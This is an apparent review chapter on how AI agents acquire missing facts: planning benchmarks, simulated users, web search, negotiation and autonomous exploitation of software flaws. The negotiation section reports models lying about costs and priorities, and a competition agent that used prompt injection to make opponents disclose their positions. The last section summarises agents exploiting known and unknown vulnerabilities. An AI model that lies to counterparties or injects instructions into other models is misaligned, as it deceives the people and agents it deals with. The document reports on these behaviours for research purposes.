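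In each task, the agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. The operator who wants the plan knows a few facts that the records lack, for example that a lorry broke down that morning or that staff follow an unwritten rule. The agent can question the operator, run optimisation software and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but it is told that the first plan is the one that counts, so it should ask before planning.

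The operator answers only specific questions, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and not general ones like "Any other constraints?" Otherwise, one general question could reveal everything.

### The loss of a plan and the regret of a fact

Because these are optimisation problems, software can work out the best plan and score any other plan against it. A plan that breaks one of the true constraints has a loss of 1. For a workable plan,

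loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan

with a maximum of 1. If the best delivery route is 100 km long, a workable route of 110 km has a loss of 0.10.

Regret measures how much it can cost not to know one particular fact. Suppose the records allow the 100 km route, but the driver may have to return early, in which case only the 110 km route works. An agent that doesn't know has to choose one of them. The shorter route has a loss of 1 if the driver must return early. The longer route has a loss of 0 in that case and 0.10 otherwise, so it is the safest plan, and the regret is its worst possible loss, 0.10. For a fact h,

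regret(h) = minimum over all plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

Unlike the value of information, this requires no estimate of how likely the fact is.

Information that lowers the highest possible profit has zero regret if it doesn't change the best decision. In one task, the agent decides how to blend ingredients for sweets. Today's price of glucose syrup cuts the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so an agent loses nothing by not asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

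Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a dial-a-ride service, which drives passengers from door to door in two vehicles. The records allow vehicle 1 to stay out until 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Only the first fact affects which plan is best, though both sound equally important. To tell them apart in advance, an agent would have to draft a plan and check which return times could change it. The 43 tasks contain 95 facts like the second one.

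The regret of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 for an agent with only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts. Between the same two agents, the regret of a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride rises from 0 to 0.141. A good agent would therefore reconsider what to ask after each answer.

A fact can be unsafe to ignore even when the regret is 0.007. That figure is the loss from the safest plan, which an agent that trusts the records has no reason to choose. If the agent keeps vehicle 1 out until 11:00, the plan fails and the loss is 1.

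### Good planners with the wrong facts

Tang and colleagues ran four models on all 43 tasks, once with every fact given and once with an operator the models could question. Lower losses are better.

| Model | Loss with all facts | Loss when it had to ask | First plans that would fail | Loss after revisions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 0.42 | 8.2 |
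| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 0.45 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 0.45 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.62 | 0.6 |

The acquisition gap, measured in loss, ranges from 0.56 to 0.81. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek have almost the same gap, although GPT-6.1 Sol planned much better in both settings. DeepSeek also failed many of the biggest tasks when it had all the facts, which kept its gap from being larger. GLM did better than DeepSeek when given the facts and worse when it had to ask for them, but its lead when given the facts is fewer than four tasks and could be due to chance.

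GLM-5.3 Flash was the best interviewer of simulated patients in Hx2Dx Arena, but here it asked almost no questions. A doctor with a one-sentence referral obviously has to ask questions, whereas a planner with a full set of records can produce a plan straight away. A model's skill at seeking information in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of its skill in another.

The models that did ask were not very good at telling deciding facts from look-alikes. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the deciding facts and 41% of the look-alikes. The figures were 39% and 32% for Gemini, and 43% and 38% for DeepSeek. Each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so no single difference is convincing, but all three models learned a larger share of the deciding facts than of the look-alikes.

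This comparison relies partly on hindsight. Before asking, an agent can't know whether vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which changes nothing, or by 9:00, which might, so even an ideal agent would uncover some look-alikes. It should still favour the deciding facts, but the models did not do so on the 17 large tasks where the best plan is known exactly. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the deciding facts and 39% of the look-alikes, about what we would expect from random questions.

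### Why revisions hide poor asking

When the operator rejects a plan, the agent learns without asking that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan caused the problem. GLM asked fewer than one question per task, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 once the operator started rejecting its plans. The other three models began between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45, so their final plans alone would make them look equally good at finding things out. Outside a test, the agent may not learn of a mistake until the plan is already being carried out.

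Revisions helped much less on the 17 large tasks, where all four models still ended with losses of 0.77 to 0.82. Tang and colleagues suggest that feedback does little when the problem itself is too hard. That may be true of DeepSeek, but GPT-6.1 Sol had a loss of only 0.07 on these tasks when it had all the facts. Its loss after revisions probably comes from facts it never learned, since each task hides two to five deciding facts and two rejections may not expose them all.

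### How people answer

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The team wanted these participants to answer as readily as an expert would, so it gave them the hidden facts, a check on whether each plan would work, and an optional helper that pointed to the fact a question was about. For comparison, a language model played the operator with the same facts and one simple prompt, which is how most benchmarks simulate a user.

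People wrote shorter replies than the default simulated user. After a wrong plan, they left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The simulated user left it out in 7%.

| Who held the facts | First plan fails, facts given | First plan fails, had to ask | Last plan fails, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.3% | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Default simulated user | 3.0% | 48.5% | 6.1% |

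These are matched comparisons, and the first row is rare in having real people as the source. The acquisition gap is 27 points with people and 46 with the simulated user. The gap is therefore real, but the simulation may exaggerate it. People gave slightly more facts per reply, which may have helped the first plan. The helper may also have mattered, and with so few sessions the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. After a rejection, the agent recovered more with the simulated user, which nearly always supplied the missing fact.

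For the main tests, the team built a simulated user called CalOp that reproduces the habits of the human participants. CalOp withheld the correcting fact in 48% of its replies. On 24 of the smaller tasks, DeepSeek's first plan failed 16 times with CalOp and 14 times with the default simulated user. It failed only once or twice when DeepSeek received all the facts at the start. The main result therefore holds with either simulated user.

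### What simulated users do to a test

Most of the tests in the earlier sections rely on simulated users, and a growing number of studies compare simulated users with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and the highest rate with any of them was 77.8%.

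Simulated customers in this study tended to supply too much information too early. A typical one gave a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, whereas a person might write only that they needed help with a return. An agent facing such a customer has less to find out, so the test will understate its acquisition gap. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how people behave, some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall realism score fell.

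The bias doesn't always make tests easier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent did worse with people than with a simulated customer on moderately difficult tasks, but better on the hardest ones. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five simulated runs, but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American participants. Chance explains part of this, because an agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail it five times in a row in 33% of cases. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference as large as many between competing agents.

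The agent's success rate was 11 points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. Its results with the simulated customer were closer to its results with the Standard American English speakers.

Simulated users rarely lose patience. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. Customers who did not buy showed resistance in 25.1% of the real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. When told that it could lose interest, the model was less eager on average, but too reluctant when playing customers who did buy.

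A model loses nothing by asking extra questions if the user never leaves. Some real patients would have given up long before the end of GPT-6 Luna's interviews in Hx2Dx Arena. A benchmark could account for this by making the user more likely to leave with each question.

A simulated user may also correct errors that a person would miss. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had GPT-6 Luna play the user in real conversations, starting just after the assistant had agreed or disagreed with something the user believed. Real users objected to 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. Luna objected to 27.1% of both, mainly when the assistant was wrong. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user repeated the claim, while Luna explained why it was false.

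In a test of information seeking, this habit would give the tested model facts it never asked for. The habit varies between simulators, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement more like people do, although they objected about twice as often. Language models also labelled the data in this study, including judging who was right, so the exact figures are less certain than the difference between simulators.

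Some simulated users are more convincing. In *TRACER* (2026), people who compared a real and a simulated conversation spotted general-purpose models over 98% of the time, but spotted a model trained to imitate users only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test based on coding sessions, people mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgments. However, these comparisons don't test whether a simulated user reveals missing facts too readily, which it can do even if it sounds human.

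Benchmark designers often add strict rules to stop simulated users from giving too much away, but these rules can make them less forthcoming than real people. In Ask2Decide, as in HiL-Bench, a broad question such as "anything unusual today?" gets no useful reply, although a real dispatcher would probably mention the broken lorry. Strict rules widen the acquisition gap, while talkative simulated users narrow it, as may have happened in the Oxford trial.

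The true gap may therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured with a simulated user. Very large gaps, such as those in Ask2Decide and HiL-Bench, are unlikely to come from the simulation alone, but a difference of a few points between two models could. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

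### Searching the web for the wrong thing

An agent doing web research can look up most facts itself, but only the person asking knows what they have in mind. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that each fit both a well-known answer and a more obscure one, which is the correct answer. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns to hit a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The description fits baseball, but the correct answer is Hornussen, in which players strike a puck with a long, whip-like rod. The agent could question a simulated user who knew the distinguishing details but could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

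OpenAI's o3 had the best score with full details, 71.5%, but scored 10.0% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5 had the best score when models had to ask, 13.7%, and scored 67.9% with full details. The acquisition gaps are therefore 61.5 points for o3 and 54.2 points for GPT-5. Searching alone helped little, since GPT-5 got 7.6% right from memory and 9.5% with web search but no questions.

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to overconfidence. On a sample of 50 questions, they raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20, but GPT-5 still asked fewer than two questions on average. When they forced it to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%, so it could evidently ask useful questions but usually didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 gained a little from the same requirement and GPT-4o mini got worse, so the quality of their questions was also a problem.

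Part of the gap comes from how the test was designed. The user can only answer yes or no, so the model has to think of a puck before it can ask about one. Deng and colleagues also rewrote any question that at least two of three models had answered by searching alone, which kept the guessing baseline low.

All these models are now more than a year old. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested newer ones in June 2026 with the DiscoBench benchmark. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each require a chain of searches and contain one to three ambiguities. For example, one chain starts from an award-winning game by Pathea Games, but the studio has two such games. An agent that picks the wrong one can continue through the remaining steps without finding a contradiction. If the agent asks, a simulated user supplies a clue, in this case the name of the award.

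Tao and colleagues also ran five of the models on unambiguous questions. They gave every model a second attempt at the ambiguous questions, with a prompt that warned of possible ambiguity and encouraged the model to ask questions.

| Model | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | Acquisition gap (points) | Ambiguous, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 40.8% | 40.2 | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.4% | 35.5% | 38.9 | 38.9% |
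| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.4% | 43.1% | 28.3 | 50.2% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 Preview | 45.5% | 16.1% | 29.4 | 24.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 42.9% | 16.1% | 26.8 | 15.2% |

Gemini's lead of almost ten points over Doubao disappears when the questions are ambiguous. Doubao's narrow lead there could be due to chance, and Gemini moves ahead again with the warning, so this is at most a weak rank reversal. The gaps are smaller than in InteractComp, but the models are newer and a clue is much more informative than a "yes", so we can't use the two benchmarks to measure how much models have improved.

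When models asked questions, they usually asked the right ones. Qwen3.6 Max asked only about one question per 14 tasks, but 95% of its questions addressed the real ambiguity. In Ask2Decide, by contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol asked many questions but chose them badly. The difference is probably due to the search results. Once a search has turned up two award-winning games, it is obvious what to ask, whereas nothing in a set of outdated records shows which entry is wrong.

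Tao and colleagues compared what models did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached. Models that searched and then asked got past the step 93.4% of the time on average. Those that guessed succeeded 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% after more. Tao and colleagues conclude that models often see several candidates but keep searching when they should ask. The results fit that conclusion, but models may also search longest at the hardest steps, which would lower the 51.9% figure. The 93.4% figure is high partly because the clue models received when they asked was written to resolve the ambiguity.

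### When a search test rewards memory

Without the search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 19.9% of the DiscoBench questions, while Doubao answered 2.4%. A test can overstate how well a model finds information if the model can answer some of the questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this problem in BrowseComp, a well-known set of difficult web-search questions.

Without tools, models answered between about 20% and 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools, 44.5%, and reached 73.0% with them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them. MiniMax therefore looks slightly better on the usual score, which allows tools, but much more of its score comes from memory.

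The first section's formula can separate the two. Treat the score without tools as the guessing baseline g, and assume that a model always answers correctly once it has found the deciding facts, so that s is 1. The chance of finding them is then

q = (score with search − g) / (1 − g)

This gives 0.51 for MiniMax and 0.62 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek found more of the answers it lacked before searching. The calculation assumes that searching never makes a model abandon a correct answer, but it sometimes does.

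*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that models use search mainly to confirm answers they already suspect. In one test, it let models search a fixed library after removing every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax scored 44.5% without searching and 8.0% with it, and the average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. In ordinary searches, more than half of the queries came from the models' own ideas rather than from anything they had read, and models used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after finding it. The drop in scores is weaker evidence of a fault than these search patterns, because it can be reasonable to doubt a remembered answer when a thorough search finds no support for it.

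The team then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them without tools. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the new ones don't seem to be harder to research.

Some models' scores fell far more than others'. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 on BrowseComp, 68.0% to 51.4%, but trailed it on the new questions, 33.9% to 37.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat MiniMax M2.5 by ten points, as the formula would suggest. Because the models had to find the relevant documents themselves, these results can't show how much of the remaining difficulty is in finding the facts rather than putting them together. The new questions will also lose their advantage over time, because models trained after May 2026 may have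 learned the answers.

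## Negotiating with hidden preferences

In a negotiation, a person who holds facts the other side lacks often does better by hiding them. The simulated operators and patients in earlier sections sometimes left facts out too, but they had nothing to gain by it.

A negotiator needs to know the other side's priorities (which issues matter most to them), their limit (the worst deal they would accept) and their alternatives (what they will do if the talks fail), which largely determine their limit. Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree on a price and a delivery date. Its preferred price is worth 8 points to the buyer, and its preferred delivery date is worth 2. For the seller, price is worth 3 and delivery 7. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points, for a total of 10. If the buyer gets its price and the seller gets its delivery date, they get 8 and 7, for a total of 15.

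Both sides prefer the trade, but the buyer can't tell this from its own numbers. If the seller also valued price at 8 and delivery at 2, the same trade would give a combined 8 + 2 = 10 points, no more than splitting everything. The trade adds 5 points only because the two sides have different priorities, and one of them has to discover this difference.

People have begun to leave this work to AI agents. In December 2025, about seventy Anthropic employees let copies of Claude buy and sell for them, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, as Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Should Know What?*

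### Telling agents what the other side wants

Few studies test the same models with preferences both disclosed and hidden, so the evidence on the acquisition gap is thinner here than in medicine or software. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, come closest to a standard matched comparison. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model from 2025, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In 100 negotiations, each agent knew only its own preferences. In another 100, each also had a ranked list of the other's priorities. An agent scored 0 for a deal no better than walking away and 1 for its ideal deal.

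The two agents' joint score averaged 1.096 with preferences hidden and 1.148 with both lists, a gap of about 5%. This may overstate the benefit of having the lists. In a repeat of both conditions, the joint score in completed deals was higher with both lists (1.165 against 1.100), but more negotiations failed (13% against 5%). If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the informed pairs did slightly worse, at about 1.01 against 1.05.

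The lists also did not reliably help the agent that had them. When only the seller had one, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The agents' written reasoning shows that they usually understood the lists, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything in return. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. Making the agents name a concession and a matching demand before every offer did not produce more efficient deals.

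The gap under the first section's formula is small here mainly because Qwen3-235B did only slightly better with the facts (s) than without them (g). A stronger negotiator could have a larger gap.

### When knowing more makes a deal worse

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten mostly newer models, all at a low reasoning setting. In one game, two copies of a model swapped two kinds of goods in 90 different markets. Each agent knew what both sides owned and how much it valued each good. It learned either nothing about the other side's values, only which good the other side preferred, or the exact numbers. In another game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price.

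The table compares results at the last two levels of information, as a percentage of the largest possible joint gain. In the auction, the ranking gives the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs.

| Model | Ranking only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| **Swapping goods** | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
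| **Auction** | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With two issues, an agent can find the best swap if it knows which one the other side values more. If it also knows the exact values, it can work out how much the other side might concede. In the example of price and delivery, a seller who knows the buyer's numbers could demand its preferred delivery date and half of the price issue. The seller's score would rise from 7 to 8.5 and the buyer's would fall from 8 to 4. The buyer may accept because it still gains something, but the joint total would drop from 15 to 12.5.

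Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raise the proposer's gain but shrink the total. In the 30 markets where the second agent had more scope for them, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had been missing good swaps, so exact values helped them more than the harder bargaining hurt them. With ten kinds of goods, good swaps are harder to find, and exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models.

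The auction fails in a simpler way, when the buyer bids less than the seller asks. Suppose an item is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. A buyer who knows the cost might bid $45, and a seller who knows the value might ask $75. They don't trade, although any price between $40 and $80 would have suited both.

In the earlier sections, the score with all the facts was an upper limit on what a good seeker could achieve. That isn't true of the joint result of a negotiation, because someone deciding alone can always ignore an unhelpful fact, but a negotiator can't stop the other side from using what it knows. Which model is the better choice can also depend on what is disclosed. Grok 4.7 led Claude Sonnet 5 by about 4 points in the auction with rankings and trailed it by 30 with exact values. This isn't a rank reversal in the sense used in the first section, because the auction agents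 couldn't ask for information.

### What agents learn by talking

In the swapping game, the prompt encouraged agents with no information about the other side to ask for it. Erdogan and colleagues varied the length of the conversation on six of the markets. Going from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's joint gain by 30.6 points when values were hidden and by 2.8 points when they were disclosed. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern, so conversation made up for some of the missing information. The agents might have learned it from answers to their questions or from the offers the other side refused.

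*Mind or Message?* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examines how well agents work out each other's priorities. Agents from two unnamed model families held 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts, each covering five issues. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed. The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but 76.6% of the deals missed the outcome both sides wanted on that issue, and the average deal left 20.5% of the possible joint value unclaimed. Picking at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have left 24.1% unclaimed.

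After each negotiation, a model reading the transcript from one side's position correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Some of that success came from assuming that the other side wanted the same things. Li and colleagues gave identical transcripts to a reader with its own stake in such deals. It was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched those it was trying to infer and 51.6% when they were reversed. In the two-issue example, a buyer who assumes the seller shares its priorities will think the seller cares mostly about price and will never propose the trade.

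The reader was almost as confident when it was wrong (0.520) as when it was right (0.537), so its confidence would be little help in deciding whether to ask another question. Pairs with more accurate readings also reached only slightly better deals, losing 20.0% of the joint value while the others lost 21.3%. Since no pair negotiated with preferences disclosed, the study can't show how much of the loss came from missing facts.

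Few studies directly count how often negotiators ask questions, and those counts are old. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found active listening and probing in 30% of human negotiators' strategies, but in under 5% of each tested model's strategies. All the models tested were small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini.

The largest set of negotiations comes from a competition that MIT ran in February 2025. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times about a chair, a rental contract and a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that agents that asked more questions reached more deals and got more value from them. This is only a correlation, because the agents that asked most also tended to be warm, positive and grateful, and any of these traits could have kept the other side talking. Walsh's *The surprising power of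 warmth in AI negotiations* reports that the overall winner reasoned through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before it made any offer.

Some models negotiate well without being told the other side's preferences. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses cases from a business-school course in which each side has private instructions. On a job offer with several issues, 23 pairs of MBA students reached an average joint value of 0.874. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.960, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.800. If 1 is the best possible deal, as the scale suggests, knowing the other side's preferences could have raised GPT-5's result by at most 0.04.

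Zhu and colleagues also added a step before each message in which the model inferred the other side's preferences and planned its tactics. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 0.903 and Grok 3's rose from 0.854 to 0.962, while GPT-5's barely changed. Either the inference or the planning could explain the gains.

Results were weaker in the simulated marketplace of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), where Claude reached or nearly reached the largest possible joint gain in 21.2% of 160 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%.

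### When the source has a reason to mislead

A seller who cares mostly about delivery may claim that price is vital, to get something in return for conceding on it. Models mislead each other in this way. Zhu and colleagues found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with roughly 10% or less for some xAI models.

In one of Erdogan and colleagues' transcripts, a seller lied about its cost and lost a profitable sale. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. When GPT-5.1 offered 25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that this would earn it 2.6, then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 concluded that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused that too, and both ended up with nothing. The first section's formula doesn't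 cover this case, because it assumes that an agent either learns the deciding fact or doesn't, whereas GPT-5.1 received a false answer about it.

Agents can also give away too much. One entry in the MIT competition used prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message for the other model to obey. It told its opponents to reveal their positions, then held out for the terms they had disclosed. It was among the best at claiming value for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents were. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study, said in a release from MIT Sloan that agents can be "easily tricked into revealing their private information". A model may therefore obtain hidden facts in a negotiation test without being good at asking for them.

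### What ideal bargainers would lose

Even two perfect negotiators would miss some worthwhile deals. A buyer who would pay up to $80 has a reason to claim a limit of $50, and a seller whose cost is $40 has a reason to claim it is $70. If both do this, a trade that would benefit both falls through.

One trading rule removes the incentive to lie about valuations, but it needs an outsider to subsidize each trade. Both sides report their valuations, and they trade if the buyer's is higher. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can improve its own price by lying, because that price depends only on the other side's report. If the seller reports a cost of $40 and the buyer reports a value of $80, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $80, so the outsider has to supply the other $40.

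Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade when each side's valuation is private and the ranges of possible valuations overlap. The result assumes that taking part is voluntary, both sides act in their own interest, and nobody subsidises the deal. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) sets out these conditions.

The size of the loss depends on the ranges. Suppose both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and write d for the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be

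∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

The best rule that meets the conditions allows a trade only when d is at least 1/4, which gives

∫₁⸝₄¹ d(1 − d) dd = 9/64

That is 27/32 of the full amount, or about 84%. Ideal bargainers would therefore show a gap of at least about 16% in this case, however well they asked. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule captures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distribution of valuations, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

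The failed sale between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 is weak evidence of bad bargaining. The agents knew that both valuations were drawn uniformly from 20 to 100. Under the best rule for that range when valuations are hidden, agents would skip every trade worth less than 20, and this one was worth 4.2. A third of the markets in that bargaining game were worth 15 or less, so failures to agree in those markets are also weak evidence of bad bargaining when valuations are hidden.

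*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a fairer standard for supply contracts by comparing agents with an ideal bargainer that has the same private information. For price negotiations, *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instead tries to separate an agent's own mistakes from the effects of its opponent's behaviour.

The theorem applies only to losses that come from self-interest. Two agents that told each other the truth could find every worthwhile trade. In half of their conditions, Li and colleagues instructed both agents to describe their priorities truthfully. The agents still lost 19.5% of the joint value, compared with 21.6% when they were free to mislead. Most of that loss therefore probably comes from how the agents asked, listened and made offers.

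## Exploiting known software flaws and finding unknown ones

When nobody has noticed a security flaw in a program, a model can find it only by examining and testing the program. Unlike a negotiator, who can question the other side, the model has nobody to ask, because the developers don't know about the flaw either.

Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's developers do not know about it, and a one-day once it is public but some users have not installed a fix. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database contains short descriptions of many public flaws. Researchers can therefore test a model twice on the same isolated copy of a program, once with the description and once without it. In both runs the model has to exploit the flaw, which means making the program do something it should prevent, but without the description it has to find the flaw first.

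The first run only approximates the information-given setting, because the model must still work out some facts. The descriptions are brief and often don't explain how to exploit the flaw.

### GPT-4 with and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal and other tools, and told it to exploit 15 flaws, nearly all in open-source software. With public descriptions of the flaws, it exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without them, it exploited one (7%), an acquisition gap of 80 percentage points. The 87% depends on repeated attempts, since a single attempt succeeded only 40% of the time. Nine other models exploited nothing even with the descriptions, so the study measures the gap only for GPT-4.

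Memory doesn't explain the high score. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those.

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting one, and described GPT-4's need for a description of the flaw as fortunate. If AI generally needed such descriptions, it would mainly threaten systems whose owners were slow to install fixes. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) repeats the 87% success rate and mentions that GPT-4 had the descriptions, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the rate without this condition. The second survey also describes a follow-up study in which teams of communicating agents exploited flaws that nobody had told them about, so the need for a description was partly a limit of using a single agent.

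Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. The first section's formula, with q at 1/3, s at 0.87 and g at about zero, predicts a score of 29%, four times the measured score. Correctly identifying a flaw evidently helped GPT-4 less than being given its description. GPT-4 also took slightly fewer actions without the description (21 on average, compared with 24), although it had more to do.

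Fang and colleagues noticed that the agent usually picked one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. GPT-4 never identified ten of the flaws, and this premature commitment would explain many of those failures.

### When any flaw will do

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications, using GPT-4o in three agent programs with five attempts at each flaw. The best success rate was 25% with the description and 13% without it. The difference is much smaller than in the earlier study because GPT-4o usually failed even with the description, so removing it could lower the success rate by at most 25 percentage points. The two best results may also come from different agent programs, in which case this isn't a matched comparison.

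One of the three programs, AutoGPT, did better without the description. No program exceeded 13% in that setting, so AutoGPT's advantage was at most five flaws and could be due to chance. It may also have arisen because the test counted any of eight kinds of successful attack, whichever flaw made it possible. The logs show that without a description, AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the testers had in mind. In one case, the intended flaw was on an obscure page of a payroll system, but AutoGPT broke in through a different flaw on the login page.

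AutoGPT could have done the same with the description, because the scoring rule did not change. But an agent given a description tends to pursue the flaw described, even when that flaw is hard to exploit.

Seeking can therefore be the easier task when the target isn't fixed. Suppose an agent exploits a described flaw 25% of the time, and the same program has five other flaws, each of which the agent would find and exploit 8% of the time. If these chances are independent, the agent will succeed with at least one of the five in

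1 − (1 − 0.08)⁵ ≈ 34%

of cases, which beats 25%. If only one particular flaw counts, it will succeed in 8%. In the medical benchmarks, each patient had one final diagnosis, so a doctor could not succeed by finding some other disease. An attacker who would be satisfied with any way into any company has AutoGPT's freedom. The people defending a system don't have it, because fixing one flaw leaves the others open.

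### Which missing fact matters most

A hint level is the amount of help a model gets on a task, from none to nearly everything. Comparing a model's scores on the same task at different hint levels can show which missing fact holds it back.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied how much AI agents were told about 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. At the lowest of three levels, an agent received only the application's address. At the next, it also learned which pages contained flaws, and at the highest, it also learned the type of flaw on each page. Six AI systems attempted each application three times.

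Naming the pages raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points, equivalent to exploiting 24 more flaws. Also naming the type of flaw brought smaller, less consistent gains. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, exploited 16.1% of the flaws per attempt without hints and 33.0% with them.

The main cause of failure was too little exploration. Without hints, GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. Deeper flaws may also be harder to exploit once reached, so too little exploration may not explain the whole drop. But both results fit the idea that agents often fail because they never reach the right page.

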